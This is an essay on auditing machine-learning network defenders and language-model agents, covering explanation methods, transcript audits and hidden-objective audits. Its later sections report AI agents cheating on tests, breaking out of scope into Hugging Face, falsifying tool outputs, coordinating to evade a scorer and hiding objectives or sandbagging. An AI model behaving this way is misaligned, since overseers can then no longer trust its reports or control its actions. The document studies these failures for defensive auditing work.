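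To follow the advice from Adebayo and colleagues, a developer must already suspect a particular signal. For attributions, the developer has to choose an input that contains the suspected signal and explain the score of the class that the signal marks. For TCAV, somebody has to name the concept and collect examples of it.

Their measure for unknown signals may make the problem look harder than it is, because it uses only clean images. A developer who explained a random sample of the training data would come across the tag, since it appears throughout one class. The search is easier with flow records because their columns have names, so a developer can average the attributions over thousands of flows and see a port number at the top of the list. This doesn't work for a background blur or for Meander's habit of never returning to a cleaned host, because neither has its own column.

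### People looking for planted faults in agents

The most encouraging result for agents comes from the video game Space Invaders. In *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (2021), Olson and colleagues asked people without machine-learning expertise which of two agents was flawed. One agent could not see the position of its own ship. Each explanation was a generated picture of a slightly different game state in which the agent would have acted differently. According to Rachum and colleagues, the explanations raised the share of people who identified the flaw from 57% to 90%.

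This task was easier than the one in the dog-breed study, so the two results may not conflict. Participants knew that one agent had a flaw, had a normal agent for comparison, and would have been right half the time by guessing. The result shows that explanations can help people decide which of two agents is faulty, which is useful when a developer has to choose between two versions. It does not show whether people would suspect a fault in a single agent that scores well.

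Interactive tools let people choose what to look at. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) describes a simulated driving agent that changes its behaviour after a planted trigger event, in one case by starting to ram other cars. Graduate students used an interactive tool to search for the trigger. Rachum and colleagues, one of whom helped design the tool, report that this kind of querying makes people better at identifying faulty behaviour. Only thirteen students took part, and they knew that a trigger existed.

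People's opinions of an explanation are a poor guide to its value. In *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), generated counterfactual pictures helped participants understand the strategies of game agents, but did not satisfy them. Participants scored 50% of the maximum, compared with 37% in an earlier study of saliency maps (also called importance maps), though the comparison across studies is rough. Explanations can also do harm. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports experiments with 1,150 participants in which people given uninformative explanations were worse at predicting a classifier's decisions than people given none.

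### Randomising the model

At a minimum, an explanation of a model should change when the model does. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested this in two ways in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compared the saliency map at each stage with the original. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

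Plain gradients and GradCAM, which computes importance from the last convolutional layer, passed. Guided BackProp and its combination with GradCAM failed, because their maps barely changed even when every weight was random. The maps looked convincing because they resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines the shapes in a picture without using any model. Guided BackProp's high score for the known tag may have the same cause, since a tag has sharp edges and a method that outlines shapes will mark it whether or not the model uses it.

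As the network's layers were randomised, the signs of the integrated gradients values became random almost at once, but the outline of the bird in the picture stayed visible through many layers. The outline persisted because each attribution includes the factor $(x_i - x_i')$, the difference between the input and the baseline, so an input equal to its baseline always gets zero. If a network defender's baseline is an observation without alerts, only active alerts can get nonzero values. An untrained defender's explanation would then list some of the same alerts as a trained one's, and a reader might find both plausible.

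The test can rule out an explanation method but can't show that it works. A method that turned the weights into meaningless numbers would pass, because its output would change with the weights. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that the outcome also depends on how the tester randomises the weights. A developer can run the test on a security agent with little effort by explaining the same 100 decisions with the trained policy and with a randomised copy, then discarding the method if the lists of important inputs look alike.

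### Intervening on what a saliency map highlights

An explanation can depend on the model and still mislead the person interpreting it. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) surveyed 46 claims about game-playing agents that researchers supported with saliency maps. In 40 of them, the researchers used the map to propose or support an explanation of the agent's behaviour. Only three included any further experiment.

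Atrey and colleagues then tested three such claims by changing the game's state and having the game render the result, so that every screen was one the game could produce. They used one agent for each of two Atari games and three kinds of saliency map.

In Breakout, the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks. The map highlighted the area around a tunnel through the wall, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels. When the researchers moved the bricks sideways, the tunnel was still there but the highlighting around it changed, even when they moved the ball and paddle to match. The highlighting depended on the tunnel's location, so it was not evidence that the agent had learned to aim at tunnels in general.

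In the maze game Amidar, enemies near the player seemed to get more attention. For one of the five enemies, the recorded play showed a modest correlation in that direction (−0.275 between distance and saliency). When the researchers moved the enemies closer or further away, that correlation shrank to −0.028, and the correlations for the other four were also near zero.

The third claim concerned Amidar's displayed score, which the map highlighted through most of the game, although a player does not need it to choose a move. The researchers froze the score, reset it, randomised it or made it count down. The agent's rewards changed in every case, typically because it died early, but the maps hardly changed. The strength of the highlighting therefore did not indicate how much harm a change would do. Yet the map had drawn attention to a real dependence that few people would have thought to test.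 (Some of the harm may have come from the unfamiliar numbers on the screen.)

### Comparing methods on security models

Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security*, compared six methods on four detectors: two for Android malware, one for malicious PDF files and one for vulnerable source code. They used six criteria:

- **Accuracy.** Removing the inputs with the highest attributions should quickly lower the model's score for its decision.
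- **Sparsity.** Few inputs should have high attributions, because an analyst can't review thousands of them.
- **Completeness.** The method should produce a usable explanation for every input.
- **Stability.** Repeated runs should pick the same top inputs.
- **Efficiency.** The explanation should arrive without delaying the analyst.
- **Robustness.** An attacker should not be able to separate the explanation from the decision.

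Integrated gradients, gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) need access to the network's internals. LRP passes the output score back through the layers while keeping its total constant. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA only query the model. They randomly alter the input many times and fit a simple formula to the model's outputs.

| Method | Accuracy (lower is better) | Sparsity (higher is better) | Complete | Overlap between runs | Seconds per explanation |
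|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 0.431 | 0.886 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.3 |
| LRP | 0.454 | 0.873 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.05 |
| Gradients | 0.600 | 0.867 | Yes | 1.000 | 0.005 |
| LIME | 0.582 | 0.772 | No | 0.353 | 0.21 |
| LEMNA | 0.702 | 0.612 | No | 0.289 | 180 |
| SHAP | 0.823 | 0.757 | No | 0.279 | 4.8 |

Warnecke and colleagues recommend integrated gradients and LRP, which did well on everything except robustness, where all six methods got the lowest rating. The query-based methods had a problem specific to security data. They fit a formula to the changes in verdict when features are randomly deleted. A few features make an app look malicious, while very many make it look harmless, so deleting features at random from a harmless app almost never changes the verdict, and the formula has no changes to fit. Warnecke and colleagues estimate that this left more than 65% of the data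 for one Android detector without a proper explanation.

The high rank of integrated gradients is consistent with its mixed result in the randomisation test. Its top inputs do affect the trained model's output, as the accuracy criterion requires, but a person looking at the picture might be unable to tell whether the model was trained or random. None of the six criteria measures whether an analyst would discover an unknown fault.

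Warnecke and colleagues found suspicious features in these datasets that nobody had planted. The PDF detector relied partly on the number of US letter-sized boxes in a document. One Android detector treated the combination of a touchscreen, a launcher entry and internet permission as a sign of a harmless app, although malicious apps often have all three. The source-code detector gave weight to semicolons and brackets. These findings support the earlier point that named features make artefacts easier to notice. However, the researchers did not retrain the detectors without these features or test them on other data, so the findings remain well-founded suspicions. They may be wrong about another feature they list as an artefact, the number of trailer sections in a PDF. A PDF gains another trailer when somebody appends changes to it, which an attacker might well do.

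### When the audited party supplies the model

Explanations can be deliberately falsified. Warnecke and colleagues summarise earlier work in which researchers altered an input so that the explanation changed but the decision didn't, or the decision changed but the explanation didn't. The owner of a model can also hide a shortcut from query-based methods, because these methods send randomly altered inputs that look unlike real data, and a model can detect them and respond differently. Such attacks are harder on programs and source code than on pictures, because small changes often break the file, but nobody has a general defence.

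Manipulated explanations are mainly a problem for audits, because a developer who is debugging has little reason to deceive themselves. An explanation from a supplier is part of the supplier's claim about the model, so the auditor should compute the explanations independently, on the exact model that will be in use, and choose the inputs without telling the supplier.

If the supplier allows only queries, the auditor can train a copy on the model's outputs and explain the copy. Warnecke and colleagues tried this with two detectors. On average, about 70% of the copy's ten most important features matched the original's for one detector and about 55% for the other. A supplier can still deceive the auditor by answering the auditor's queries differently from other users', since the copy is trained on those answers. Counterfactual pairs built from ordinary-looking traffic are harder to evade, because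 the model can pass only by distinguishing the test from normal inputs or by behaving as the auditor wants.

### Explanations as a source of hypotheses

Defenders of these methods can accept most of this and reply that an explanation only has to suggest what to test. Atrey and colleagues, for example, recommend saliency maps only for exploration. There is good evidence that explanations can serve this purpose. The saliency map in Amidar highlighted the displayed score, attributions revealed odd features in four security datasets, and Trustee's trees led to experiments that exposed serious faults.

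The reply fails if nobody runs the tests, and nobody had run them for 43 of the 46 claims in the survey. It also gives no reason to trust a model whose explanations look sensible, because the planted blur led to no useful hypothesis. Each false alarm also wastes the developer's time on testing a signal that the model ignores.

*Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025) automates the whole cycle of guessing and testing. A language model proposes a feature that a vision model may rely on, tests this on generated or edited pictures, and states a conclusion. It then checks the conclusion on new pictures that should get high or low scores. If the scores do not fit, it starts again, for up to ten rounds. The researchers tested it on 130 models with 18 kinds of deliberately planted reliance, and its conclusions improved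 with repeated checking. It also found faults that nobody had planted or reported. One widely used model recognised teachers partly by the classroom behind them, and an object detector relied on crosswalks to find pedestrians.

This revises the pessimistic result of 2022, because the investigator was not told the planted feature in advance. However, it found the feature using the highest-scoring pictures and its own experiments rather than attributions. The planted dependencies were also easy to describe, since Li and colleagues built each model by combining an object detector with a detector for the extra feature. An investigator of network defenders would need a simulator to generate its test cases, and might not test for a fault as abstract as Meander's habit.

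*UNMASK* (2026) takes a similar approach to text classifiers. For each suspected cue, it looks for real training texts that contain the cue but not its usual label. If the classifier still predicts that label more often for these texts than for texts without the cue, *UNMASK* runs a counterfactual test on the cue. This screen saves effort, but it can't work when the cue and the label always occur together, as the attacks and their recording dates did in the IoT dataset.

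To judge whether explanations are a worthwhile source of hypotheses, researchers need to compare developers who have them with developers who spend the same effort without them. Rachum and colleagues have designed such a comparison for reinforcement-learning agents but have not yet run it. A language model acting as the programmer gets a broken agent and one explanation method, and has to repair the agent. The score is how well the repaired agent performs. One control group gets no explanation method, and another gets a description of the fault.

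In one planned fault, the agent discounts each later step by 70% instead of 1%. A treasure worth 10 that lies two steps beyond a treasure worth 1 then counts as only 0.9, so the agent takes the smaller one. An attribution might show that the agent ignores distant treasure, but the programmer could find the cause, a number in the training code, by reading that code. The group without explanations may therefore do well. The programmer also knows from the start that the agent is broken, so even this experiment will not show whether an explanation would make anyone doubt an agent that seems to work.

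## Auditing language-model agents from their actions and stated reasons

A language-model agent writes reasons for what it does. Its transcript, the full record of one task, contains the instructions, the reasoning before each step, and every tool call with its output. If the agent isolates a machine, an auditor can look up the reason it gave, whereas the developer of a neural-network defender has to rely on surrogate trees and attributions.

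An agent's stated reason is also an output of the model, and it may not describe what led to the action. Yang and colleagues trained an agent that learned to search the web whenever a question carried an irrelevant label. Such an agent could explain each search by saying it needed to check a fact. An auditor should therefore compare the agent's stated reasons with its actions, and give the actions more weight as long as the agent cannot alter the record of them.

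### A transcript audit, step by step

Suppose a company tests an agent on a case in which it has to decide whether a laptop is infected. The audit has five steps:

1. Before reading any transcripts, write down the permitted scope and the success condition. Here the agent may read the logs of the laptop and the mail server, and may not change anything. It succeeds if its verdict is correct and a log entry that it read supports the verdict.
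2. Compare every action with the scope, and the final answer with the success condition.
3. Classify the departures. They may be honest mistakes, actions outside the scope, forbidden routes to a correct answer, or attempts to hide any of these.
4. If a program or another model did the classifying, have people check a sample of its labels.
5. Rerun the task with the suspected cause changed.

The following transcript is invented.

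| Step | Reason the agent wrote | Recorded action | Auditor's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Find out what ran on the laptop this morning | Reads the laptop's process log | Permitted |
| 2 | Look for a suspicious attachment | Reads the mail server's log | Permitted |
| 3 | See how analysts closed similar cases | Opens a file with the correct verdicts for the test | Outside the scope |
| 4 | The process log shows an infection | Reports the laptop as infected | Correct verdict, forbidden route |

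The laptop is infected, so a test that scores only verdicts counts this run as a success. Someone who read only the reasons would probably miss the problem too, because all four sound competent. The auditor finds the problem by comparing the third action with the list of permitted logs and by checking the process log, which contains no sign of an infection.

The last label still assumes that the agent used the file. To test this, the auditor runs the case 20 times with the original file and 20 times with a version that contains a wrong verdict. If the agent reports an infection in 19 of the first 20 runs and 4 of the second 20, its verdict mostly follows the file. If it reports an infection in 19 runs of each set, it broke the rules by opening the file but could do the work without it.

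The sample in step 4 has to include transcripts that the automated labeller passed. Suppose the labeller flags 40 of 2,000 transcripts and people confirm 36 of them, so 90% of its flags are correct. The reviewers then read 300 of the 1,960 unflagged transcripts and find departures in six, or 2%, which suggests about 39 in the whole unflagged group. By that estimate, the labeller found slightly less than half of the departures.

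### When the treatment of cheating decides the result

METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI models, faced this classification problem when it assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR's usual measure is the 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR counted it as cheating when the model improved its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or by using strategies that the task disallowed. In some runs, the model obtained hidden information about the tests or the expected answer. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than for any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

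| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs of the same model produced all three results. The estimate can vary this much because it depends heavily on a few long tasks, and leaving out the cheating attempts removed all the data for several of them. For example, a model might solve three of ten long tasks honestly, cheat on four and fail three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four tasks are dropped. Since the time horizon is the task length at which the success rate crosses 50%, the treatment of cheating can make the horizon longer or shorter than these tasks.

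None of the three ways to score cheating is neutral. Counting it as failure may underestimate a model that could have solved the task properly but found a quicker way. Counting it as success measures how well the model obtains a passing mark by any means. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating would be fair only if the model cheated on a random selection of tasks, but it probably cheats more on those it cannot solve.

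METR does not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It concluded that the model was not far beyond other leading models, but based this on benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend. METR also believes that the prompts and the exact task wording affect how often a model cheats, so another tester might find a different rate.

Agents that test defences are harder to audit because they are supposed to exploit bugs. A technique that counts as a solution when used on the target is a breach if the agent uses it on the scoring system. Only the written scope distinguishes the two, so the auditor has to settle the scope before seeing the results.

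### Inferring why agents attacked Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. Each agent had to attack a program through one specified vulnerability and retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these helped break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to The Decoder, OpenAI first reported that the agents broke in to steal solutions to a benchmark.

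Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reached a different conclusion. Two of them work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts, along with more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They concluded that the attack was mainly an attempt to find out how the benchmark's automated scorer worked. ("Motive" here is shorthand for the goal that best explains what an agent did.)

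Part of their evidence is the order of events. The benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of its targets cannot be exploited through the specified vulnerability, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat usually had one of these impossible tasks. Within hours, the agents could produce the correct flag for any task. But they had read the benchmark's published description and expected the scorer to examine their transcripts and reject a flag obtained by a forbidden route. Joint projects to make the flags look legitimate made up most of the agents' activity in the day or so before the attack, and the attack developed from these projects.

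The investigators also examined the reasoning that agents wrote as they joined. They had GPT-5.6 Sol label the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, with several labels allowed per agent. It marked 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 in solutions or other agents' recorded attempts, 66 in shared infrastructure or credentials, and 21 in helping other agents. Since most agents had both of the first two motives, these counts do not show which mattered more. When the model had to pick one primary motive per agent, it chose the scorer for around 60% and solutions or recorded attempts for roughly 30%.

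It seems safe to conclude that wanting information about the scorer was one of the agents' motives, because the order of events and the written reasons agree. The evidence that it was the main motive is weaker. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check the labels carefully, and they consider the two leading motives hard to tell apart, because an agent might have wanted recorded attempts to learn how the scorer treated them. If the model mislabelled 16 of about 60 agents in favour of the scorer motive, the order of the two motives would reverse. The first search for access to Hugging Face began when one agent became interested in a restricted dataset of recorded attempts, which fits either motive. The 100 agents also joined an attack already under way, so their reasons may differ from those of the agents that started it.

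The choice of GPT-5.6 Sol as the labeller is another weakness. The same model accounted for about 5% of the agents in the attack, and the investigators noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. They could not rule out that it had misled them. They used it because many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words), far more than three people could read in six days. Labelling the same 100 transcripts with a model from another company would have been a useful check.

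They also could not carry out the fifth step of an audit. About 95% of the agents ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had made unavailable even to its own researchers, so nobody could repeat the runs with one thing changed. An obvious experiment would be to tell the agents truthfully how OpenAI scored them. The scorer did not examine transcripts, and an agent could have passed by submitting the flag it had worked out. If the agents attacked Hugging Face to get past an imagined check, knowing this should remove most of their reason to do so, although they would still be cheating.

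### What written reasons can establish

In a sample of 10 to 30 transcripts from this incident, Wijk and colleagues found that agents often acknowledged that their own or other agents' actions were not intended. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." At least 20% of the agents expressed a clear interest in altering their transcripts. Such statements can help an auditor distinguish an agent that knowingly exceeded its scope from one that misunderstood its instructions.

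The record of actions was less reliable in places. At least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contain tool calls whose output an agent had deliberately falsified. All the cases the investigators found were small and obvious tests, but subtler ones would have been harder to find. The agents showed no sign of trying to falsify their reasoning. An auditor could therefore learn what happened in the falsified steps from the reasoning but not from the recorded output, although auditors usually trust recorded output more.

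METR considers this kind of openness partly a result of how OpenAI trains its models. OpenAI avoids training against the chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes before it answers or acts. If training penalised a model for writing that it intends to cheat, the model might learn to cheat without writing it down. METR was therefore somewhat reassured that GPT-5.6 Sol's misbehaviour was easy to see. It would worry more if a future model showed much less misbehaviour, because that could mean either that the model behaves better or that it has learned to avoid detection. METR thinks a test before release cannot determine which is true, because doing so requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

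The incident shows that agents sometimes write down incriminating reasons, but not how often they leave them out. The investigators found frequent reasoning about getting past automated security checks but only rare, weak reasoning about hiding from people. Transcripts alone cannot show whether the agents hardly considered human reviewers or considered them without writing it down.

A tester can estimate how often a known cause goes unmentioned by applying counterfactual pairs to the reasoning as well as to the action. Suppose the tester adds a cue to 100 tasks and the agent's action changes in *n* = 40 of them. If the agent mentions the cue as a reason in *m* = 10 of those 40, then

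$$\text{omission rate} = 1 - \frac{m}{n} = 0.75$$

In three quarters of the cases where the cue changed the action, a reader of the transcript would not learn that it had. The count *n* should exclude changes expected by chance. The result applies only to that cue, because an agent could mention a hint in its instructions without mentioning an alert feed it has learned to distrust.

### Searching for an objective that somebody planted

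To measure how well audits work, researchers can train a model to have a hidden objective and ask auditors who do not know it to find it. The best-known experiment of this kind is *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025), summarised in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). One team trained a language model to exploit known biases in a reward model, a model that grades answers during training, and not to reveal this objective. The auditing teams used behavioural tests, tools for examining the model's internals, and searches of the training data. Several teams identified both the objective and the specific biases. Their success depended heavily on having samples of the training data, and the team without them failed.

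This is discouraging for outside auditors, because a company that buys a security agent will rarely receive its training data. However, one experiment with a single model cannot establish a detection rate. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) had the same limitation. Sandbagging means deliberately performing below one's ability in a test. The experiment used ten models and one team of auditors, which the researchers considered too few to estimate how often such audits succeed. Several techniques looked promising only after the auditing game, when the researchers already knew which models were sandbagging, and they did not treat this as strong evidence that the techniques would have worked during it. They also found that people were still better than automated auditors at detecting sandbagging.

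In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) automated the auditor so that they could repeat the experiment many times. They planted 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country, in a language model with 70 billion parameters. They trained four versions for each behaviour, 56 models in all, by combining two ways of teaching it (conversations that demonstrated it or documents that described it) with two ways of training the model not to confess. The auditor was an agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model that newer ones have since overtaken. It questioned a model, stopped after writing 25,000 tokens, and then made ten guesses at the planted behaviour. A run counted as a success if another language model judged any of the ten correct. Each combination of model and tool had 16 runs.

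| Tool the auditor had besides ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, with many prompts from a helper model | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's next message, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Completing an answer whose opening words are supplied, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Summaries from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Adjusting the model's internal values towards honesty | 22.3% |

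The first three tools barely mattered without the helper model, when success rates were between 34.5% and 35.0%. Tools that examine a model's internals sometimes improved on ordinary chat but did worse than the best prompting tools. That is good news for auditors who can only query a model. (Some of the prompting tools still need more control over the input than an ordinary chat window allows.)

The auditor's success rate varied widely between models. With the best tool, it succeeded in 86.6% and 82.6% of runs on the two groups that had learned from documents. The overall average of 58% therefore implies a rate of only about 31% on those that had learned from demonstrations. Faults in a real security agent probably come from training examples and rewards, which resemble demonstrations more than written descriptions, so the lower figure may be the better guide to how well an audit would work.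 Success also depended on the behaviour being sought. Using only chat, the auditor found a concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs but a tendency to defer to users in 17.

These rates also overstate the auditor's usefulness. It succeeded if any one of its ten guesses was right, but in practice somebody would have to investigate all ten. Every model had a planted behaviour, so the success rate does not show how often the auditor would wrongly flag a model without one. The auditor looked for behaviour in conversation, whereas a security agent's hidden objective might show only in its tool calls.

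Sheshadri and colleagues found that some tools produced good evidence when tested separately but did not help the auditor. It used them too little, could not separate useful output from noise, or failed to turn the evidence into a guess. They also showed that asking a model directly is a poor test. The models often admitted their hidden behaviour before the extra training but rarely did afterwards, although the behaviour remained.

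### Logs that an outsider can use

An outside auditor needs a log that the agent could not have changed. In the Hugging Face case, agents edited some logs, but OpenAI recorded the transcripts separately, so these edits did not change what the investigators read. The falsified tool outputs did reach the transcripts, because the agents had tampered with the step that carried out their commands. A safer design would have a separate machine record the commands that ran and their outputs. As in a simulator, the log should contain both the action ordered and the action executed.

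The auditor also has to know how much of the activity the transcripts leave out. Wijk and colleagues began with about 80 transcripts and later had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. These contained only about 30% of the relevant activity. OpenAI then supplied a set of 1,196 transcripts, chosen by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. To check coverage, the investigators drew 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that posted each one. They estimated that they had slightly over 90% of the activity on the board. The check worked because the messages and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. An auditor of a network defender could similarly compare the agent's log of isolated machines with the network equipment's records.

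Smaller gaps in the transcripts also took up the investigators' time. The transcripts recorded when a run started and ended but not when each action happened, so the investigators had to reconstruct the timeline. They also mistook an agent's name for a phase of a project until their third visit. A time and a fixed identifier on every entry would have prevented both problems. The log should also include the agent's full instructions and the actual scoring rules, since much of what the agents did is explained by the difference between the real scorer and the one they imagined.

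OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the published incident report, and it limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts of reasoning. The investigators state that nothing important to their conclusions was removed, except where they note otherwise. For the June assessment, METR warned that OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information, and that the public should not treat the assessment as formal oversight. The Decoder reports that METR has since asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones or review the company's investigation.

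The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to record events automatically and their logs to be kept for at least six months. One high-risk category is safety components of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introductory text excludes components used solely for cybersecurity. The Act would therefore probably not require logging for an agent that defends a network unless the agent belonged to another high-risk category, for instance because the employer also used it to evaluate staff.

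### Checking an incident report against the evidence

Analysts in a security team usually read a short report instead of the log. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepFaith*, describe a system that writes such reports for a learned network defender and checks them. The defender's software supplies the evidence: the estimated stage of the attack, the most important events and their times, the chosen action and a reason for it. A language model turns this into a summary, a timeline and a justification. The system then splits the report into single claims and calculates

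$$F = \frac{\text{claims that match a fact in the evidence}}{\text{all claims in the report}}$$

If *F* is below 0.8, the model writes the report again. In one example the score is 0.83, which a report would get if five of its six claims were supported. The system accepts this score, so the analyst may receive a report in which one claim in six has no support.

| Method | Faithfulness (*F*) | Share of event times that match the evidence |
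|---|---|---|
| Language model with ordinary prompts | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Language model that reasons first | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| DeepFaith without the final check | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| DeepFaith | 0.92 | 0.88 |

Asking the model to reason before writing helped much less than giving it organised evidence. The faithfulness score of 0.92 is partly due to filtering, because the system uses the same measure to decide which reports to keep. Without that filter, faithfulness was 0.86, still well above the scores for ordinary prompts. The paper also reports that unsupported claims fell from 32% to 8%, but this is the same result, since the unsupported share is one minus the faithfulness score.

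Another comparison raises doubts about the measurement. Phan and colleagues tested fixed templates that copy fields directly from the evidence. The templates scored only 0.72, meaning 28% of their claims had no match. The paper defines an invented event as a claim without a match, yet in a separate analysis of 200 reports, the templates' rate of invented events was only 5.2%, the lowest of any method. The paper does not explain the difference. The matching may have rejected correct claims that were worded differently, which could be tested by having people check a sample.

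Even a perfect score would show only that the report agrees with the defender's output. If the defender mistakes a nightly backup for an attacker moving between machines, a report that repeats the mistake still counts as fully faithful. The stated reason for the action comes from an explanation module, so it can be wrong in the same ways as other explanations of a learned policy. The score also doesn't penalize omissions, so a report with a single true claim would get 1, although Phan and colleagues separately measure how much of the evidence each report covers. An auditor would have to check the claims against the machines' original logs and look for important events that the report leaves out.

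## Repairing the fault and building agents that are easier to inspect

After experiments confirm that an agent relies on an artefact, the developer still has to remove the fault, and the repaired agent may come to rely on another artefact. This happened with a password-guessing detector that Beltiukov, Gupta and colleagues (2023) repaired in *In Search of netUnicorn*.

### One repair in three rounds

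The detector has to recognise an attacker who tries one password after another on a web service. Beltiukov and colleagues recorded the training data on a university campus, where more than 40 small computers acted as the service, its users and the attackers. The users logged in with valid passwords, while the attackers ran Patator, a tool that tries common passwords from a list. The test data came from a different network of machines rented from three cloud companies. They built a platform called netUnicorn to describe such experiments in a few dozen lines of code, so that they could change one detail and record the data again.

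In each round, they trained four kinds of model on 84 features of each flow and used Trustee to extract a tree from every model. The table shows F1 scores. The campus scores are for the training data.

| Model | Original data: campus | Original data: clouds | Second dataset: campus | Second dataset: clouds | Third dataset: campus | Third dataset: clouds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.62 | 0.88 | 0.94 |
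| Boosted trees | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Random forest | 1.00 | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| TabNet (a neural network for tables) | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.97 | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.95 |

With the original data, all four trees first checked whether a packet's time-to-live value was at most 63. LIME and SHAP also ranked this feature first in all 100 decisions the researchers explained. None of these explanations showed why the feature predicted attacks, so the researchers examined the network. The campus network is flat, and almost all the machines that produced harmless traffic had the same time-to-live value. On the cloud network, harmless traffic arrived with other values, and the detectors raised false alarms.

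For the second dataset, Beltiukov and colleagues used a more varied mix of machines for both kinds of traffic, but the scores on the cloud network barely improved. The new trees all started with the TCP window size in the server's first reply. This feature carries some real information, because a flood of login attempts can overload a server and change its window. But the researchers expected only a weak link and judged the feature to be a second shortcut. The later comparison by Wang and colleagues supports that judgement, because window size changed greatly between a fast network and a slow one.

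For the third dataset, the researchers changed the attack so that every guess opened its own connection, which also slowed it down, and increased the amount and variety of harmless traffic. The cloud scores rose to between 0.92 and 0.95, while the campus scores fell. A developer who looked only at the campus scores would have rejected the best of the three datasets. The trees now split on packet sizes and how much they varied, which makes sense because repeated guesses look more alike than ordinary use does.

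The result has two weaknesses. The last round changed both the attack and the harmless traffic, so the scores do not show how much of the improvement came from removing the window-size shortcut. The researchers also checked the cloud scores after every round and continued until those scores were good, so the cloud network was no longer an independent test and they would have needed a third network for one.

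Beltiukov and colleagues saw no other shortcuts in the final models but warn that they cannot guarantee there are none. In another experiment, the attacker guessed passwords with a different tool, Hydra, and the average F1 score fell to 0.84, mainly because the detectors missed attacks. Part of what the detectors had learned was therefore specific to Patator. Training on both tools raised the average to 0.93, but this does not show how the detectors would handle a third tool.

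### Where a repair can act

Recording new data is slow, so Beltiukov and colleagues also tried faster repairs. Doubling the original dataset with more traffic of the same kind gave cloud scores of only 0.51 to 0.57. Deleting the suspect column had mixed results. Without time-to-live, TabNet's score on the original data rose from 0.66 to 0.87, but the score for boosted trees fell from 0.61 to 0.55. Without window size, the neural network and TabNet reached 0.91 and 0.89 on the second dataset, while boosted trees and the random forest scored only 0.58 and 0.63. The researchers conclude that these repairs perform poorly in every round. That seems too harsh for the two neural networks, which came within six points of the scores they reached with the third dataset. The tree-based models may have used another column that carried much the same information.

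A developer can change the data, the observation, the reward, the training objective or the architecture. The table applies each change to the invented defender that restores servers in response to an alert on the office machine where the scripted attacker always starts.

| Where the repair acts | Repair in this example | Kind of fault it suits | What it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data or simulator | Start attacks from many different machines | A correlation that comes from how somebody set up the recording or the script | The new data may contain new artefacts |
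| Observation | Delete the alert | An input that the task never needs | The agent loses real evidence, or finds the artefact in another input |
| Reward | Raise the penalty for a Restore | A reward that favours unwanted behaviour | The agent may exploit the new reward, and old scores are no longer comparable |
| Training objective | Penalise the alert's effect on Restores elsewhere | An input that is useful for some decisions but not others | The agent may satisfy the penalty and keep the shortcut |
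| Architecture | Forbid restoring a server without evidence from that server | An action that is never acceptable in certain states | The rule may block the right response to an unforeseen attack |

Changing where the attacks start is the best first choice because it removes the reason the defender learned the shortcut. A higher penalty would make the defender restore less often, but the alert would still predict break-ins during training, so the defender would probably keep using it. Deleting the alert would leave the defender unable to notice attacks that do start on that machine. Most of Roy and Minu's detectors similarly stopped detecting DNS beaconing once the suspect columns were removed.

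The fixed rule is attractive for an audit because it holds however the policy was trained. But an intruder who silences a server's alerts would then be safe from a Restore. Developers of language-model agents often have to rely on such rules because they may be unable to retrain a model supplied by another company. They can still remove a tool, restrict what a tool can access, or require a person's approval.

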